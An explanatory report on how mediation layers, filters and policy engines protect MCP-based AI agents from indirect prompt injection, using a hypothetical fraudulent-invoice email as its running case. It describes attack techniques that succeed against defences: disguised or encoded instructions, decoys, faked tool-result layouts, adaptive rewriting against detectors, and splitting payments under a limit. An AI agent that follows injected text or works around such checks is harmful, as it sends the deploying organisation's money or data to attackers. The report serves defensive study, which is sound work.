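# Firewalls and mediation layers between AI agents and their tools: how they work, why few products have them, and who must fix the flaws

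## How an agent calls a tool, and which companies stand along the way

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool can be almost any software, such as a mailbox, a file store, a database or a payment service. The model only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments, and another program must then carry it out.

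Choosing a tool call and carrying it out are separate steps, so different companies can supply them. Many products connect the two through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents find and call tools. Anthropic started it in late 2024 and, according to the developer guide *MCP in 2026*, gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. By July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports over 950 tool servers in the directory of the company's own assistant. Tool servers are programs that offer tools over the protocol and run them.

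An organisation that buys an agent may therefore depend on four or five suppliers. Each supplier's part can work as intended while the combination does something nobody wanted. Companies have disagreed about who must fix such flaws.

### Five companies and one invoice

In a hypothetical example, company A, the agent developer, builds and sells an office assistant that runs on a language model rented from company B, the model provider. The assistant uses tools from two vendors, reading mail through company C's tool and paying invoices through company D's, both over MCP. Employer E, the deployer, has bought the assistant and connected it to E's mailbox and bank account. The protocol maintainer writes the MCP standard but handles none of the traffic.

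One morning an employee in E's accounts office asks the assistant to go through the day's mail and pay the invoices that are due. One message carries the name of a regular supplier. It asks E to pay an invoice of 4,800 euros to a new account, and the account belongs to a fraudster. The assistant then works through a loop:

1. **Request.** The employee's sentence reaches A's program, which MCP calls the host.
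2. **Tool descriptions.** The host asks each tool server for a list of its tools. For every tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists and sends them to B's model with the request.
3. **Proposed call.** The model returns a tool call instead of an answer: search the mailbox for today's messages.
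4. **Execution.** The host reads the tool name and arguments out of the model's reply and sends them to C's server, which runs the search.
5. **Result.** C's server returns the messages as text, and the host adds that text to the conversation.
6. **Next step.** The host sends the whole conversation back to the model, which proposes another call: pay 4,800 euros to the account given in the email. The loop runs on until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

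Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the software on Anthropic's service combines the tool definitions, including the descriptions in step 2, with the developer's own instructions to form one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation). Sentences written by C and D are therefore in the same block of text as A's rules. The model never receives a tool's code, so it has only the description to rely on. A tool vendor can also reword that description later. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, allows a server's list of tools to change over time.

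Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, write the loop as a short formula. Let M be the model, T the user's task, Cᵢ the i-th tool call and Oᵢ = Exec(Cᵢ) the result of running it. The next call is then

Cₜ₊₁ = M(T, (C₁, O₁), …, (Cₜ, Oₜ)).

Every new call depends on every earlier result. Once the fraudster's email is part of O₁, it can influence the payment in C₂ and anything after that.

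### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, here A's assistant. It creates a separate client within itself for each tool server, and each client talks only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation history and is responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining the user's consent.

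A tool server can run locally or remotely. The client starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. A remote server runs on other computers, usually the vendor's, and the client reaches it over the web. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a local server typically serves one client and a remote server typically serves many.

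Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* warns that a local server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it. Without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach), a mail tool could therefore also open the employee's other files. A remote server has no such access to the machine, but its vendor can change it at any time without the customer installing anything. Both servers in the invoice example are remote.

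### What each company can see and change

| Handover | What crosses | What the receiving company sees | What a company can change or stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to A | The employee's request and E's access rights | The request, and later the whole conversation | A decides which tools to offer and which checks to run |
| C and D to A | Tool descriptions | The wording and the schemas, but not the code | A can edit a description or drop a tool; C and D can reword theirs later |
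| A to B | Request, descriptions and all results so far | Everything that A sends | B shapes the next proposal through its training of the model |
| B to A | A proposed call | Tool name and arguments | A can run the call, alter it, hold it for approval or drop it |
| A to C | Search terms | The search and the mailbox, but not the employee's request | C can restrict which messages it returns |
| C to A | The text of the email | The full text | A can remove or mark passages before B's model reads them |
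| A to D | Amount and account number | The payment, but not the email behind it | D can refuse, set a limit or ask for confirmation |
| D to A | Confirmation or refusal | D's account of what happened | A can show it to the employee or pass it only to the model |

The information needed to catch the fraud is split among several companies. C is well placed to judge whether the message really came from the supplier, and D may know that the receiving account opened last week. Neither learns what the other knows, partly because MCP deliberately isolates servers from each other. This protects E's privacy, since a payment company should not read E's mail, but it also means that D receives only a well-formed payment order from an authorised customer. A and B both have the email and the proposed payment, but of the two, only A can stop the call directly.

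The protocol's rules do not quite match this distribution. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It recommends that clients show the arguments to the user and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. A person "should" also be able to refuse a call, which in technical standards means strong advice rather than a requirement. Sanitising outputs gives C little help here, because a mail tool is supposed to deliver polite requests from suppliers.

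The companies' positions can also change. Anthropic's *MCP connector* lets a developer connect the model provider's service directly to remote tool servers, without running a client. If A used it, B's service would send the calls to C and D. A could still allow or block individual tools, but it would no longer stand between each proposal and its execution as it does in the table.

### Why text from a tool can work as an instruction

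A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The employee's request, A's rules, D's tool description and the fraudster's email are all in that sequence. Labels can mark where the email begins and ends, but the labels are also tokens, and the model has only learned tendencies about how to treat them.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers stop this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine can never interpret the surname as part of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent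 because they make no internal distinction between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'". David C adds that a complete remedy may never come. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the security firm Pillar Security told a London trade conference that there was still no reliable mechanism for enforcing privilege boundaries between system prompts, user requests and retrieved content, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

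In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent places text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They found that instructions on a web page worked even when hidden from human readers. They also described delivering the instructions by email, and foresaw assistants that would read a malicious message, gather personal data and email it out with no human involved.

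In Yu and colleagues' notation, the attacker replaces one result Oₜ with an altered O′ₜ, and the model computes its next call from O′ₜ. The invoice email can do this without hidden text or odd phrasing. The employee asked the assistant to pay invoices, and an invoice normally states an account number, so the account number is data that the task requires. The sentence telling E to use this account in place of the old one is an instruction. Both look like ordinary business correspondence, and an honest supplier that had changed banks would write much the same thing.

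### The confused deputy

Security engineers called the underlying fault the "confused deputy" problem long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it which file to use for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

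Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program with authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. The assistant fits the description closely. E has given it the right to pay, the fraudster has no such right, and the fraudster supplies an account number much as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. (MCP's own security guidance uses the term more narrowly, for a flaw in how some servers handle login consent.)

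Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to a particular object. The user would give the compiler a token, called a capability, that both identified a file and authorised writing to it. A user who had no token for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. David C doubts that language models can be fixed this cleanly and calls them "inherently confusable", but endorses a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If this rule were applied strictly, the assistant would lose the payment tool as soon as it opened a stranger's email. That would protect E from this fraud, but E would have to pay its invoices some other way.

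### What a mediation layer adds

A mediation layer is any component outside the model that can inspect, change or refuse what passes between agent and tool. It can act before or after a call executes. Yu and colleagues put theirs after execution, where a module P cleans the result, so the model receives P(Exec(C)) instead of the raw result Exec(C). *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that can judge a proposed call before it executes.

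B can train its model to give the employee's request priority over text found in emails, which lowers the chance that the model proposes the fraudulent payment. Training cannot bring that chance to zero, and when it fails, nothing else stops the payment. A mediation layer controls what happens after the model has been fooled. If A's program refuses every payment to an account that E has not approved beforehand, the refusal holds however persuasive the fraudster's email is. David C therefore wants designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code with fixed rules, that limit what the system can do. Few agent products document such safeguards.

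How much the layer helps depends on what it checks and what information it has. Aalto University's *Defending LLM Systems*, a course text, lists four things to validate around a tool call: that the tool exists, that the arguments match the schema, that the current user or task permits those arguments, and that the result is safe to pass on. The 4,800 euro payment passes the first two checks. Only a check on whether this task permits this account, or a check on the email before the model reads it, could catch the fraud, and both need information from outside the call. A layer that relies on a language model is also weaker because an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

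### Measuring protection and its cost

A layer that blocked every tool call would stop every attack and make the assistant useless. Researchers therefore report protection and usefulness together, and most of the designs discussed here come with results from the same test suite. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent carries out tasks with working tools while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's text. They define three measures:

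- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim.

The last two figures need not add up to 100%. Suppose the employee's mail also contains a genuine invoice from a printer. If the assistant pays the printer and ignores the fraudulent request, the case counts towards utility under attack. If it sends 4,800 euros to the fraudster, the attack has succeeded. If the suspicious email leads it to pay nobody, the attack fails but the genuine invoice also goes unpaid, which only the utility figure reflects.

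AgentDojo covers four task areas: office work with mail, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; travel booking; and banking. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals. Within each area the designers paired every task with every goal:

| Area | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
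| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The suite has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so results from different years may come from different sets of cases. Fixed code scores each run by inspecting the simulated accounts and mailboxes afterwards, for instance to see whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injected instruction that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

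In the original tests, the agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and attacks succeeded against the best performers in fewer than 25% of cases. A separate attack detector cut that to 8%. These figures are for models from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. This still matters when interpreting later results, since a low attack success rate can come from either a good defence or a poor agent. Benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes with no attack present, helps distinguish the two.

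The pairing of tasks and goals is also limited because in most pairs the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's request, such as forwarding a security code when the user asked about the calendar. The invoice email is harder to handle because it changes one argument of a payment the employee did request. A newer suite, AgentDyn, comes closer to that difficulty. According to *StepGuard*, some third-party instructions in AgentDyn's tasks are helpful, so an agent cannot score well by ignoring them all.

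A defence's test results depend as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of tasks. The standard AgentDojo attack inserts a message telling the agent to perform the attacker's task before the user's, and its wording is the same for every defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack and little else. They designed the suite so that other researchers could add adaptive attacks, which an attacker refines against a particular defence. A layer tested only on the standard wording may do much worse against an adaptive attack.

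## Filters that rewrite what passes between agent and tool

A filter changes content on its way to or from a tool. In the invoice example, company A could put one filter in front of D's payment tool to remove data that D does not need, and another behind C's mail tool to clean each message before B's model reads it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built such a pair and called both filters firewalls. They write that the design "achieves perfect security with high utility" on four public benchmarks. They also built a stronger attack that got past the better of the two filters in 30% of cases.

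### How the Minimizer and the Sanitizer work

The Minimizer filters what goes into a tool, and the Sanitizer filters what comes out. Each is a general-purpose language model with a short fixed instruction, so A could add them without retraining anything. Every tool call goes through five steps:

1. The agent proposes a call to a tool T with arguments I.
2. The Minimizer receives I, the user's task U and the tool's description d. It returns I′ = Min(I, U, d), a version of the arguments without personal or confidential data that the tool can do without.
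3. The tool runs on the reduced arguments and returns a result, O = T(I′).
4. The Sanitizer receives O, U and I′. It writes out a new result, O′ = San(O, U, I′), in the same format but without anything it takes for an injected instruction.
5. The agent reads O′ instead of O, and either proposes another call or finishes.

The Sanitizer's instruction describes an injection as text meant to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task. Neither filter receives the rest of the conversation or can look anything up in E's records. The design also assumes that the user's request is honest.

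*AirGapAgent* (2024) applies the idea behind the Minimizer at an earlier point. An isolated model selects the user data that a task requires, and the model that talks to outsiders receives only that selection, so it cannot leak the rest. Outsiders who invented a pretext for wanting more could extract 50–60% of the data from an ordinary agent. With the isolated selection, all the tested models scored 94–98% on privacy. Usefulness varied more, from 65.5% with Gemini Pro to 89% with Gemini Ultra, which had also supplied the labels for the test. The Minimizer's task is harder because it inspects arguments that a deceived model may already have filled with private data.

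### Results on four benchmarks

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report these percentages:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02 | 50.01 | 57.69 |
| Minimizer | 70.01 | 50.03 | 18.15 |
| Sanitizer | 74.09 | 69.15 | 0.00 |
| Both filters | 58.41 | 58.59 | 0.00 |
| Detector that only flags text | 41.49 | 21.14 | 7.95 |
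| Repeating the user's request | 85.53 | 67.25 | 27.82 |

The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack but lowered benign utility by about nine points. Adding the Minimizer lowered it by another sixteen points and left the attack success rate unchanged, since it was already zero. The Minimizer might help more against attacks that get past the Sanitizer, but the tests with stronger attacks covered only the Sanitizer.

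The Minimizer sometimes substituted new data as well as deleting too much. In one travel task, the agent asked a price tool about four hotels it had found. The Minimizer replaced them with four famous hotels in Paris and London, on the grounds that they were known to be highly rated. A model that can rewrite arguments can also introduce new ones, which would be alarming if the tool made payments.

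The loss in benign utility from the Sanitizer is less certain than the table suggests. Detailed results in the paper's appendix show benign utility of 67.68% with the Sanitizer, which would make the loss about fifteen points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly once the filter was on. They attributed two of the failures to the filter and seven to mistakes by the agent.

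The other three benchmarks gave a more mixed picture:

- **Agent Security Bench** makes the agent plan each task in at least two stages. The Sanitizer cut attack success from 68.75% to 16.33% and benign utility from 72.83% to 64.25%. Tools in this benchmark take no arguments, so the Minimizer had nothing to do.
- **InjecAgent** feeds the agent prepared tool results. Attack success fell from 8.30% to 0.30%, and from 3.80% to zero for a more emphatic version of the attacks. The open model Llama 3.3 70B was far more vulnerable, and there the basic attacks fell from 69.3% to 3.0%.
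- **τ-bench** tests long conversational tasks, to which Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attempts to steal data. Attack success fell from 56.09% to zero, while benign utility rose from 51.73% to 59.09%.

"Perfect security" therefore describes the results on AgentDojo and τ-bench, but only for the attacks in those tests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the attacks that still succeed on Agent Security Bench to attack tools whose output looks harmless, so the Sanitizer has nothing to remove.

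### What the extra model calls cost

The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result, which adds output tokens. The median AgentDojo task used 723 output tokens with the filter and 271 without it (2.67 times as many). Bhagwatkar and colleagues also report that median input tokens fell by about half, from 2,004 to 1,030. This drop is hard to explain, because the design adds a model call after every tool call.

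The Sanitizer more than tripled the time AgentDojo took to run. Without attacks, a run took 511 seconds undefended and 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer. With attacks, the times were 5,918 and 20,811 seconds. The filter was still faster than CaMeL, a design that tracks where data came from.

If A rents the filtering model from a new supplier, that supplier also receives the text of E's mail. Bhagwatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the additional calls may increase the risk of leaking private data.

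### Faults in the tests themselves

When one short instruction to a language model stops almost every published attack, the attacks may be weak or the scoring may be wrong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found both problems, and the largest was in Agent Security Bench. At each stage of a task, the agent chose its tools, and the test software then added the attacker's tool even if the agent had not picked it. Any call to that tool counted as a successful attack. Once the agent could choose freely from a set that still included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from about 70% to 9.25%, and with the Sanitizer it was 2.58%.

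The benchmark also measured usefulness poorly. Its tools return fixed responses whatever the agent asks, so the scoring only checks whether the agent called the expected tools. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step.

AgentDojo had subtler faults. Some injected texts overwrote data that the user's task needed. In one case the attack replaced the amount and the account number on a bill, so even an agent that resisted the attack could not have paid it. Some scoring rules were also too strict. A task to send a colleague a summary counted as failed if the colleague received two messages, even when one of them was the right summary.

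Correcting these faults raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. Under the same attack, the Sanitizer improved utility by seven points on the original tests but by less than half a point on the corrected ones, so most of the apparent gain seems to have come from the scoring. On the corrected tests, the Sanitizer still cuts attack success from 34.32% to 0.01%, but it also lowers benign utility from 81.97% to 67.10%. An organisation that rarely meets an attack would mainly notice the lower benign utility.

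InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness, so an agent that refused everything would do very well on it. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a defence selects the permitted tools before the task starts. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 5.58% of cases on average. With the newer Qwen3-Max, none succeeded, but in one set of tasks the agent completed only 6.19% of the work when nobody was attacking.

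### Flagging, cutting and rewriting

Detectors classify text without changing it. Most are small trained models that label a tool result safe or unsafe, and other software then withholds the unsafe ones. When a detector raises a false alarm, the agent loses the entire result, which is probably why the detector in the table above halved benign utility on AgentDojo. On τ-bench it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.90% of its tasks.

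*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes only the suspicious passage from a tool result. An off-the-shelf language model checks the result for injected instructions and copies out any it finds. Ordinary code then searches the original for those words, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The rest of the result reaches the agent unaltered, whereas the Sanitizer rewrites the whole text and could change a digit.

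Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They used four standard attacks and counted an attack as successful in a given case if any of the four worked. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 54.53% of cases. When GPT-4.1 also did the filtering, attack success fell to zero and utility under attack rose from 64.27% to 72.02%. The filter raised false alarms on 0.56% of clean results and missed 0.13% of injected ones. When the older GPT-3.5 did the filtering, false alarms rose to 11.24% and attack success to 6.84%, so the protection depends heavily on the filtering model.

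### Attacks refined against the filter

All of these figures come from attacks that were not designed for the filter being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

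Four of the twelve were detectors. An automated search repeatedly rewrote the attack text and received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. It succeeded in more than 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office policy, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate mail.

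A real attacker seldom sees a detector's confidence score, so these numbers are somewhat pessimistic. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition in which over 500 participants, with only limited feedback from the system, produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers because they are easy to install.

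The three-stage attack of Bhagwatkar and colleagues applies similar pressure to filters that remove text. They start with AgentDojo's existing attack wording. Where it fails, they try seven templates that disguise the instruction as harmless or trusted-looking information, sometimes next to an obvious decoy for the filter to remove. Where those fail too, a language model that knows how the defence works rewrites the attack for up to ten rounds, using the filter's own feedback. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, each stage added the following successes, in percent of all cases:

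| Stage | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attack wording | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Disguised instructions | 64.0 | 12.5 |
| Rewriting with feedback | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 75.5 | 30.0 |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the gap to the Sanitizer regenerating the result and explaining what it removed, which makes it less dependent on spotting a typical phrase. They compared their own design with a competitor's on one of the four task areas. Both totals are far above the near-zero rates in the original tests. The 30% is better read as a minimum, since ten rounds of rewriting is little effort for an attacker with money at stake.

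The failures they describe happen because the filter is itself a language model. In one, the Sanitizer deleted the decoy and kept the attacker's real instruction because it was labeled as a verified request from the user. In another, the attacker hid the instruction in an obscure encoding. The filter identified the encoding as dangerous but translated the instruction into plain English for the agent to read.

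A more recent test suggests that long documents make filtering harder. *MINE* (2026) describes a text filter that removes passages irrelevant to the user's question, and tests it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases on ordinary passages and in 23.20% on a long-context version. Two competing defences kept attack success low largely by discarding material needed to answer the question, and their accuracy on the ordinary passages fell to 6.20% and 9.80%. The test covered only question answering about documents, so the figures may not apply to agents that use tools.

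### Letting only expected data through

A filter that searches for attacks has to detect them even when their wording is new. Two other designs instead specify what may pass and drop everything else.

When the model decides to call a tool, Yu and colleagues ask it what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. If the agent needs the date of a meeting, the answer might be one date, written as year, month and day. After the call, a model extracts only that item from the result, leaving out any injected paragraph because it is not a date.

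Some tasks, such as summarizing an email, need the full text. For these, Yu and colleagues add a second module that shows the text to a model and checks whether the model proposes a tool call. If it does, the module either rejects the text or has the model remove the words that triggered the call.

With qwen3-32b, the two modules together reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest standard attack from 29.82% to 0.11%. They also reduced benign utility from 83.51% to 45.36%, a far larger loss than the Sanitizer's. Extraction alone kept benign utility at 63.92%, with an average attack success rate of 0.77%. Yu and colleagues used only fixed attack wordings, so these rates don't measure how well the modules would resist an adaptive attacker.

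*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) covers a related case, in which a user's agent negotiates with agents run by other companies. Its incoming firewall turns each message into a form with fixed fields, such as room type, star rating and price per night for a message from a travel company. A language model fills in the form, then ordinary code checks each entry against a list of permitted values or a data type and deletes whatever doesn't fit. The form has no field for a general message, so it leaves out flattery, urgency and commands. No list could contain every hotel name, so the firewall replaces the names with labels such as "hotel_1" until the agent replies.

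An outgoing firewall makes the user's data less precise before the agent receives it, for example by replacing a home address with "departing from the Paris area". Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the two firewalls together on 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 84% to 10% for attacks on privacy and from 60% to 3% for attempts to manipulate the agent. Task quality stayed the same or improved.

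These checks run after the language model and do not depend on its judgement, which is an advantage over the Sanitizer. They are less general, though, because each field of business needs its own form. Abdelnabi and colleagues have a model derive these forms from sample conversations, and they accept that this approach would not work for an agent reading arbitrary web pages. The code also checks only the format of an entry, so a false price passes as long as it is a valid number.

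### A false account number

Newer models have become much better at ignoring injected commands, at least in their standard wording. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 of AgentDojo's command-style attacks on GPT-5.2 without any added defence, and only 0.2% succeeded. They also tried 108 attacks that contain no command, and 49.1% succeeded. In these attacks, the attacker's text imitates the layout of a tool result, so that the model mistakes part of an email's body for, say, a separate email from a trusted colleague. The agent still does the user's task, but with the attacker's data.

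Detectors barely helped. Llama Prompt Guard 2 recognised none of the 108 attacks, and when a language model checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, attacks still succeeded 45.4% of the time. A quarter of the attacks still worked when a separate model only extracted values from untrusted text.

Choi and colleagues also tried two mechanical ways of rewriting tool results. The first strips out brackets, quotation marks and similar characters that an attacker could use to fake a layout. In tests on single tool results in JSON, a common data format, this nearly eliminated the attack, but accuracy without an attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72% because the stripping also damaged web links and file names. The second adds a random code that an attacker cannot predict to each field name. In the full agent tests, it lowered attack success from 49.1% to 28.7% and reduced utility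 by only about three points. Choi and colleagues did not test the Sanitizer.

The fraudulent invoice could get past these filters without a faked layout. If the email also told the assistant to forward E's supplier list, the Sanitizer would probably delete that sentence, because forwarding the list has nothing to do with paying invoices. But the request for 4,800 euros fits the task, and if the email gives the fraudster's account number as a fact, that statement contains no command to remove. The Minimizer would not help, since D's tool cannot make a payment without an amount and an account. Yu and colleagues' extraction would pick out the account number as the item the task requires. They acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of a payment to a doctor whose contact details an attacker has falsified.

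The Sanitizer might still treat the account number as suspicious, but it would be guessing. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report two cases in which their filter guessed wrong. In one, it flagged a genuine bill as unsafe. In the other, a tool returned the user's own account number, and the filter deleted it because it differed from the landlord's number in the request. Both errors occurred with a more suspicious wording of the filter's instruction than the one the paper gives as standard, and they are hard to reconcile with its reported false-alarm rate of zero. In E's office, a filter like this could delete the printer's genuine account number and let the fraudster's through.

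The filter in *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a language model. One rule removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, together with the new number. A separate check examines where each payment is going, and a language model can overrule some of its refusals. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill without the filter in place, this model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. With the filter, the account number was deleted, and the system never asked the model to approve the transfer.

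Lim and colleagues report that AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against any of three small models using SPILLWAY. This is weak evidence that the filter works, because one of its rules matches the benchmark's own attack template. Attack texts from a separate automated attacker succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, but they replayed those texts without refining them against SPILLWAY.

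For E, the rule on changed accounts would also delete notices from honest suppliers that had moved to a new bank. A fraudster could avoid the rule by printing the account number at the foot of the invoice without mentioning a change. The filter would then have nothing to match, and only the check on the payment itself would protect E's money.

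## Rules that allow, refuse or escalate each tool call

A policy engine compares each proposed tool call with written rules before the call runs, so it can stop a payment without judging whether the email that prompted it is deceptive. In the invoice example, company A would build the engine into its assistant or run it as a separate program, and employer E would supply the rules about whom it pays.

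### How the engine reaches a verdict

An engine can base its decision on the user, the task, the tool, the tool's arguments and the history of earlier calls. The user matters because an intern may have no right to pay anyone, and the task matters because a request to summarise the mail needs no payment. The tool and its arguments determine what the call would do. The history lets the engine add up the day's payments. The engine then allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.

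E's policy could be as short as this:

```
search_mail(query):
    allow

pay(account, amount):
    if paid_today + amount > 10,000 euros:    refuse
    if account is in supplier_register:       allow
    otherwise:                                ask the accounts manager

any other tool:
    refuse
```

The engine works down the lines for a tool and stops at the first one that applies. Suppose the assistant has paid nothing yet today and proposes three payments in turn:

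| Proposed call | What the engine finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| pay(printer's account, 620) | Total within the limit, account in the register | Allow |
| pay(landlord's account, 9,800) | Total would reach 10,420 euros | Refuse |
| pay(fraudster's account, 4,800) | Total would reach 5,420 euros, account not in the register | Ask |

The engine would give the same verdict on the third call if an honest supplier had changed banks, so it has not detected a fraud. The accounts manager would have to tell the two cases apart.

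After a refusal, the agent normally receives an error message in place of a result. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that also returns the reason for the rule. The agent can then try something else and finish the permitted part of a job, though it gives up after at most ten attempts if its commands keep failing. A misled agent could use the same explanation to look for a call that passes, for example by splitting the landlord's bill into two payments, so E's limit covers the day's total.

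### Why permission for a tool is too coarse

A simpler control that only lists the tools an agent may use would not help E, because the assistant needs the payment tool to pay any invoice. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep the intended tool but alter a sensitive argument, such as a recipient or a destination.

Li and colleagues measured how common within-tool hijacking is in AgentDojo by comparing the tool calls that each user task needs with those that each attack needs. Of the 629 cases, 524 required a tool that the user's task did not, 85 changed only arguments, and 20 fitted neither group. Of the 85, 42 were in the banking tasks. If a control stopped everything except within-tool hijacking, the attack success rate would therefore be below 14% on the whole suite, but the control would miss 29% of the banking attacks.

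ToolFence, the system they built, attaches conditions to each argument. A permission names a tool, its effect (such as reading or moving money), the number of times the agent may use it, and one of three conditions for every argument:

- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The agent must have copied the value from a particular field in the output of a particular tool.
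- The agent may choose the value freely, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

If a user asks for one $100 payment to BillPay, ordinary code refuses a $100 payment to Mallory. It also refuses a second payment to BillPay, because the agent has already used the permission.

The argument checks account for much of the protection. With Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 45.4% to 5.1%. When Li and colleagues switched off only the argument checks, the rate rose to 24.0%. This is a little puzzling, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark's tools take no arguments. Li and colleagues adapted the benchmark to their own test format, which may explain the difference.

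In a further test with 285 unauthorised calls, rules that checked only the tool's name let 89% through. Adding conditions on the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to 1.75%, and the engine refused no legitimate call. The improvement looks larger than it is because Li and colleagues had added two kinds of call to the set, those made at the wrong stage and those repeated after their permission had run out. Together these made up 226 of the 285.

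All five calls that still got through came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. An employee at E would create the same problem by copying the number from the fraudulent email into a request. Even without that mistake, checking the source would not be enough for E if the rule accepted any account number from the mail tool, because the fraudster's number came from there. Provenance labels, which record the source of each piece of data, would have to distinguish between senders. E's supplier register avoids this problem because it does not rely on the mail.

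### Who writes the rules

The register is an example of a fixed rule, which E's administrator writes once for every task. No email can change it. The difficulty is that one set of rules has to suit all the work an agent might do. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this with 20 file and email tasks on a Linux machine, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. They compared two fixed policies with rules that a model wrote afresh for each task:

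| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The results in the last column come from a single planted email, which told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to another address. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. One email is too little to establish how secure the design is, but the middle rows show the problem with fixed rules, since the strict policy stopped all work and the loose one allowed the forwarding.

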